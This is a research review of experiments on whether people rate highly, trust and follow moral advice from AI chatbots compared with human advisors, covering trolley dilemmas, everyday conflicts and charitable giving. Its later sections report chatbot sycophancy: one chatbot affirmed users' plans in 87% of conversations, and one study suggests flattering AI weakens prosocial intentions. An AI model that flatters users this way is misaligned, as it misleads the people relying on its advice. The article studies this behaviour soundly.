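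After the first advice, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 advised by a human. These rates are almost identical, but the sample is too small to rule out a difference of 20 percentage points. Of the 30 cadets who changed their answer, 28 changed it again after the second advice, and 16 ended with their original answer. Every cadet received advice, so the study can't rule out that some changed their answer just because they were asked again.

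In their written explanations, some cadets questioned the robot's standing to give moral advice. One wrote, "He is a computer program and does not know moral correctness." A cadet could hold this objection and still accept the robot's facts. Another cadet found the robot useful for intelligence but did not particularly trust its advice. Cadets with a human advisor could be just as dismissive ("He's an idiot"), but none of them doubted that he was capable of moral reasoning.

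Tossell and colleagues counted only eight of 41 cadets who mentioned trust in the advisor after the first advice, including those who made positive remarks. Yet they write that cadets frequently questioned the robot's moral authority. Most cadets wrote about the number of deaths, the innocence of civilians or the duty of soldiers. Wolff found something similar in a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, in which participants received advice from an AI and a human at the same time. When the two conflicted, participants went by the content of the advice and how helpful it seemed, rather than by who had given it.

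### What a high rating shows

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to using ratings from online participants to judge moral advice at all. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, he argues that someone reading quickly might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about long and hard. Haste was a problem in the pilot by Meincke and colleagues, who discarded about 15% of the MBA students' responses because the students had answered within 20 seconds of seeing the dilemma.

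Readers may also rate AI advice highly because it is well written. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes their result to style. Length alone cannot explain the preference, since it remained when Howe and colleagues matched the answers for length. Other features of style are harder to remove. Terwiesch told Scientific American that a persuasive writer can persuade people that the advice itself is good, and his own study cannot separate the quality of the writing from the quality of the advice. When Garcia and colleagues had one model's answers shortened and typos added, participants no longer leaned towards the model in the hardest dilemmas. But the model's original lead had not been significant, so this is weak evidence that polished writing had produced it.

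Agreement probably also influences ratings. In Aharoni and colleagues' study, GPT-4 had a larger lead on how much participants agreed with the passage than on how virtuous or trustworthy its author seemed. Myers and Everett had already found that agreement strongly predicts trust. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that participants in live conversations rated more sycophantic advisors as less manipulative, whether the advisor was human or AI.

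None of these ratings measures whether the advice is right. Meincke and colleagues asked about usefulness, and an answer can help someone think through a problem even if its conclusion is wrong. Dillion and colleagues asked about moral correctness, but participants could only report whether the advice seemed correct to them.

Readers also can't detect some faults from a single answer. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes research in which language models favoured inaction and tended to answer "no", even when the situations were logically identical. A reader would have to see both versions of a case to notice. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that models' sophisticated-sounding explanations had nearly the same profile across six morally distinct dilemmas. A reader may find one such explanation thoughtful but see it as formulaic after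 reading the other five.

The ratings are still worth taking seriously. Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so readers' considered opinion is one of the few tests of moral advice, whether from a columnist or a chatbot. Readers who don't know which advice came from the AI can't favour it for being new or reject it for coming from a machine. Appiah also sets a high standard for comparison, and two teams using different models and different sets of dilemmas found that readers rated the AI's advice at least as highly as his. Some specialists agree that the advice is good. In *Meet your new medical ethicist*, Sokol (2025), a medical ethicist and barrister, writes that ChatGPT is now a credible ethics adviser, though he recommends a second opinion from a human on important matters.

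The expert panel was too small to show that experts value the AI's advice as highly as a human expert's, as Meincke and colleagues say it did. Only six experts rated single answers, at an average of just under 5 out of 7, and 11 chose between GPT-4's answers and Appiah's. Those 11 preferred GPT-4 55.5% of the time, but the uncertainty interval runs from about 34% to 75%, so the true figure could be a clear preference for either. A larger panel could have been the best reply to Marcus, since its members think about ethics for a living.

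## Whether AI advice changes moral judgments and behaviour

Most experimenters test whether people follow advice by giving one group advice in favour of an option and another group advice against it, then comparing what the two groups decide. Ratings of the advice do not show whether people follow it.

### The first experiments

*Zombies in the Loop?* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2021) reports three online experiments on moral advice from algorithms, conducted before ChatGPT existed, with a final sample of 1,593 US residents. Participants imagined having to choose between a friend and a stranger, for example as a recruiter who thinks the stranger is more suitable for a job but feels an obligation to the friend. An advisor told them either that favouring the friend was ethically acceptable or that it was unacceptable. The table shows how many then leaned towards the friend.

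| Advisor | Advice: acceptable | Advice: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial human | 43% | 23% |
| Algorithm imitating impartial humans | 34% | 20% |
| Algorithm whose basis nobody knows | 32% | 21% |
| Algorithm imitating convicted criminals | 36% | 15% |
| Human convicted criminal | 27% | 28% |

Participants ignored the human convict's advice, but an algorithm that imitated convicts influenced them about as much as an impartial human did. They may have thought that software built from many people's judgments was better than any one of those people. Krügel and colleagues ran the human version after the algorithm version, so they did not randomly assign participants between them, which weakens the comparison.

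In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes gave arguments for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), they showed these answers to people facing a trolley dilemma, attributing each answer either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor".

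In the footbridge dilemma, 63% of participants thought it right to push the man after ChatGPT had argued for it, compared with 25% after it had argued against. Among participants told that the advice came from a moral advisor, the figures were 72% and 17%. Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot may have weakened its effect a little (the difference just missed significance), but most participants still agreed with whichever advice they received. In the switch dilemma, where the participant can divert the trolley onto a track with one person on it, the source made no clear difference.

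Most participants did not notice this influence. 80% said they would have made the same judgment without advice. But the judgments they said they would have made still depended on which advice they had read, which suggests that some of them were wrong. Fewer participants, 67%, thought that the others would have made the same judgment without advice.

The researchers analysed only the 767 of their 1,851 participants (41%) who correctly recalled both who had advised them and what the advice was. People who remember advice are probably those it influenced most, so the effect on an average reader may be smaller than the one they measured.

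### Everyday dilemmas and a chatbot with a bad record

Few people ask a chatbot about dilemmas such as whether to push a man off a bridge. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) instead used everyday conflicts between a selfish option and an altruistic one. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it would sell for $300 online.

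In Study 1, which was not preregistered, 189 people in the UK read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants thought it came from "Frederick Shields", a philosopher with a PhD. Those who read selfish advice answered about 13 points nearer the selfish end of a 100-point scale than those who read altruistic advice. The supposed source made no significant difference to this gap. Participants rated the philosopher as more trustworthy than ChatGPT when the advice was altruistic, but trusted both less, and about equally, when it was selfish.

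Study 1 is too small to establish that the two sources are equally persuasive. The margin of error on the comparison is about 11 points either way, nearly as large as the effect of the advice. But in four dissertation studies, Wolff also found no meaningful difference in influence between AI and human advisors.

Study 2, with 490 people, gives better evidence that an advisor's reputation matters little. Participants first judged a dilemma, then asked a chatbot called AdviceAI two questions of their own. Landes and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to give some participants useless advice. When one participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. Everyone then returned to the original dilemma and read sensible advice, supposedly from the same chatbot.

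On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useless chatbot at −33 and the useful one at 38. But the final advice influenced both groups. Answers after selfish and altruistic advice differed by about 24 points among people who had used the useful chatbot, and by about 29 points among those who had used the useless one. The difference between the groups was not significant, and the margin of error makes it unlikely that a bad record greatly weakened the advice's influence. Both effects are probably larger than they would be for other dilemmas, because Landes and colleagues chose two in which AI advice had already worked in Study 1. Participants also raised their rating of the useless chatbot to about zero after reading its sensible advice, so they may have decided that it had started working properly.

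General trust in AI does not seem to predict who changes their mind either. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 people in Japan about two trolley dilemmas, then showed them ChatGPT's arguments against their answers. About a third reversed their judgment in each dilemma. People who found the decision difficult were more likely to do so, but people who trusted AI were not. Adults over 65 shifted more than younger ones in the switch dilemma, but only 12% of the older group had used a language model before, compared with 84% of the younger group, so the reason may be unfamiliarity rather than age.

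### Deferring to advice or weighing its reasons

Landes and colleagues ask whether people who change their minds weigh the advisor's reasons or defer to the advisor. Students defer when they accept a physicist's word that there are more than four phases of matter. Someone weighs reasons when they can see for themselves that a friend is right to call an expensive mountain bike a poor choice for a flat commute. People can do both at once. Deferring to an unreliable source makes little sense, but such a source can still offer a good reason.

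Participants in the first two studies paid little attention to who or what was advising them, perhaps because they were weighing the reasons, or perhaps because they were deferring to any advice that looked respectable. Study 3 tested this with 663 people, who all read a recommendation to take the selfish option. One group read it with the good reasons from the earlier studies. A second group read it with only a neutral summary of the dilemma, which kept the length similar. A third group read it with absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply.

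The recommendation without reasons moved answers 6.9 points towards the selfish option, and adding good reasons did not move them significantly further. Absurd reasons moved answers 6.9 points the other way, which Landes and colleagues had not predicted. They conclude that people defer to one piece of advice at a time, checking only that it "seems good enough".

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) report a similar result from 1,269 people in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, which was published in 2026 as *Justification optional*. Their experiment used two of ChatGPT's old answers to the trolley question, with the arguments either kept or removed. The table shows how many participants thought it right to push the man off the footbridge.

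| Source and form of advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |

Participants found advice more plausible when it came with an argument, but they did not follow it more. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a painful choice welcome any way out and justify it to themselves afterwards. As evidence, they report that people who followed ChatGPT's advice found it more plausible than people who followed the same text from a moral advisor. But the higher ratings could also arise because people follow a chatbot only when its advice convinces them.

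### Whether the experiments show deference

People could have supplied their own reasons. In the laptop dilemma, the case for the selfish option is an extra $100, and the version without reasons still mentioned both prices. In the footbridge dilemma, it is obvious that five lives are more than one. A recommendation might draw participants' attention to a consideration they already had in mind, which they then weighed for themselves. GPT-4o's good reasons added little to that consideration. Two examples were that the money could pay for future upgrades and that the uncle would probably understand. The reasons may have made no difference because they were redundant, not because participants ignored them. A better test would use a dilemma in which the advisor has a reason that few people would think of.

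Study 3 also doesn't rule out that good reasons had some effect. The group given good reasons and the group given none moved 8.4 points on average. The group given none moved 6.9, so the group given good reasons must have moved nearly 10. The difference of 3 points was too small to be significant in this sample, but it is over 40% of the effect of the recommendation alone. The larger experiment by Krügel and colleagues found no such advantage, so a big effect of reasons is unlikely, at least in the footbridge dilemma.

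Participants might also have answered as they thought the experimenters wanted. Someone who answers a question, reads advice and then gets the same question again can easily guess what the study is testing. In the study by Tamura and colleagues, the experimenter reminded participants of their first answer and had them read the counterargument aloud, which probably added to the pressure to give the expected answer.

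Some results count against this explanation. Participants ignored the human convict in 2021 and moved away from the absurd advice in Study 3, so they did not go along with everything they read. But they could have guessed that nobody expected them to follow a criminal or a chatbot that cited fortune-telling squirrels. Most also denied that the advice had affected them, which would be odd if they were trying to please the experimenters. The studies give good evidence that a recommendation can influence people without an argument, but weaker evidence that those people are deferring to the adviser.

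### Advisors that inspire or instruct

If people do defer to AI, the design of the advisor matters. *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, by Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, distinguishes authority machines, which tell users what to do, from inspiration machines, which offer questions, observations or claims and let users draw their own conclusions. The paper compares this to telling a colleague that it is raining or pointing at the window so that she sees for herself.

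They share the worry that moral skills weaken without practice, and they give several other reasons to prefer inspiration in moral matters. Someone who accepts that stealing from a friend is wrong without understanding why will struggle with a new kind of case. People also owe their community their own moral thinking, since a community that always defers cannot notice when its authorities are mistaken. Finally, an advisor can inspire without being reliable, just as a colleague who keeps joking about your bad statistics might lead you to find a real mistake.

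Part of this conclusion follows from defining moral enhancement as something that must improve people's motives, which excludes advice that only makes them act better. But a patient waiting for a kidney would care more that the official in charge of the list treated everyone fairly than that the official grew as a person. The argument is stronger for advice that someone relies on for years than for advice on a single urgent decision.

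Landes, Voinea and Uszkai worry especially about advisors that give recommendations without reasons. But if people follow recommendations whether or not they come with reasons, adding an explanation will not be enough to make people reflect. The advisor may have to withhold its recommendation, as Lara and Deckers's Socratic assistant does. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai favour that design but acknowledge that thinking through a moral problem is tiring. A user who wants to avoid the effort can turn to a chatbot that simply answers.

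### Decisions that affect what people do

Advice can change people's behaviour as well as their opinions about hypothetical cases. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, found that advice promoting dishonesty made people less honest, whether an AI or a human had written it, but advice promoting honesty did not make them more honest.

Selfish advice also changed answers more than altruistic advice did in Landes and colleagues' Study 2 (22 points versus 15). Both results partly fit the prediction that people accept only advice that suits them. However, participants in Study 3 started well towards the altruistic end of the scale, so they may just have had more room to move towards the selfish end.

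In *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (Babin and Chauhan, 2026), people played three economic games, including the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split money with another. Both human and AI advice increased generosity and cooperation, but human advice did so more, and players were willing to pay more for it. The human advice was also more specific and appealed more to social norms, which could explain its larger effect even if players did not care who had written it. A 2024 draft of the paper also suggests that AI advice may leave "moral wiggle room", an excuse for acting in one's own interest.

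*AI Advice and Cooperation*, a set of conference slides, describes a chatbot that favoured one option in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The chatbot shifted players' choices towards the option it favoured, even when they knew about its bias.

Maximilian Maier and colleagues found a different outcome in an experiment on charitable giving, reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Of the 572 participants, some served as advisors. The others had a chance to win £97 and decided in advance how much of it to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Before deciding, some discussed the choice in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some did so with another participant, and some had no discussion.

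Participants trusted the chatbot far more than the human advisor, by 0.92 standard deviations, and found its advice more convincing. Yet they donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The trust result is compatible with that of Myers and Everett, who compared AI advisors with human experts. The human advisors in Maier and colleagues' study were untrained participants who wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, compared with the chatbot's 525. Only 64% of the people they advised believed they were talking to a human. When Maier and colleagues looked only at those who did, donations still did not differ, and people still trusted the chatbot more.

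The content of the advice may explain why donations did not change. When advisors suggested an amount to give, the chatbot suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. But when Maier and colleagues asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation it adapted to the user, so it did not push everyone in the same direction, unlike the dishonest advice in Leib and colleagues' experiment. The experiment also cannot rule out that the chatbot affected giving. Donations were £4.60 lower with the chatbot than with no advice, and the margin of error allows for a drop of about £10.

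### Advisors that agree with the user

The chatbot affirmed what users were doing or planning in 87% of conversations, while human advisors did so in 47%. Both very rarely challenged users openly. Cheng and colleagues (2026) had already found chatbots more sycophantic than people, but Maier and colleagues point out that most of the human replies in that study came from Reddit, where users tend to be argumentative. The new experiment's comparison is fairer because both kinds of advisor discussed the same decision under similar instructions.

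Cheng and colleagues also concluded that sycophantic AI weakens people's intentions to act for the good of others. The donation experiment cannot show whether sycophantic AI reduces actual giving, because it did not compare the chatbot with a less agreeable one.

Many people say they follow personal advice from AI, according to a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues that Maier and colleagues cite. Its title adds that the advice does not improve their well-being. Reports of following advice are hard to interpret when the AI is sycophantic, because someone whose plan it endorsed might have done the same thing anyway.

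But people sometimes choose an advisor that disagrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people and showed them replies from three AI advisors to eight everyday dilemmas. One advisor appealed to the value that mattered more to the participant but recommended the opposite of what that value seemed to favour. For example, it might tell a devoted parent to take a promotion because the money would support the children. Participants chose this advisor 40% of the time, compared with about 32% for one that matched both their values and the expected decision, and 30% for one that matched only the decision.

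Park and colleagues inferred the expected decision from a values questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with the advice they were supposed to reject. Participants were also more cautious about handing over the decision than about seeking advice, turning down all three advisors in 38% of cases when the AI would act on their behalf and in 12% when they would only consult one.
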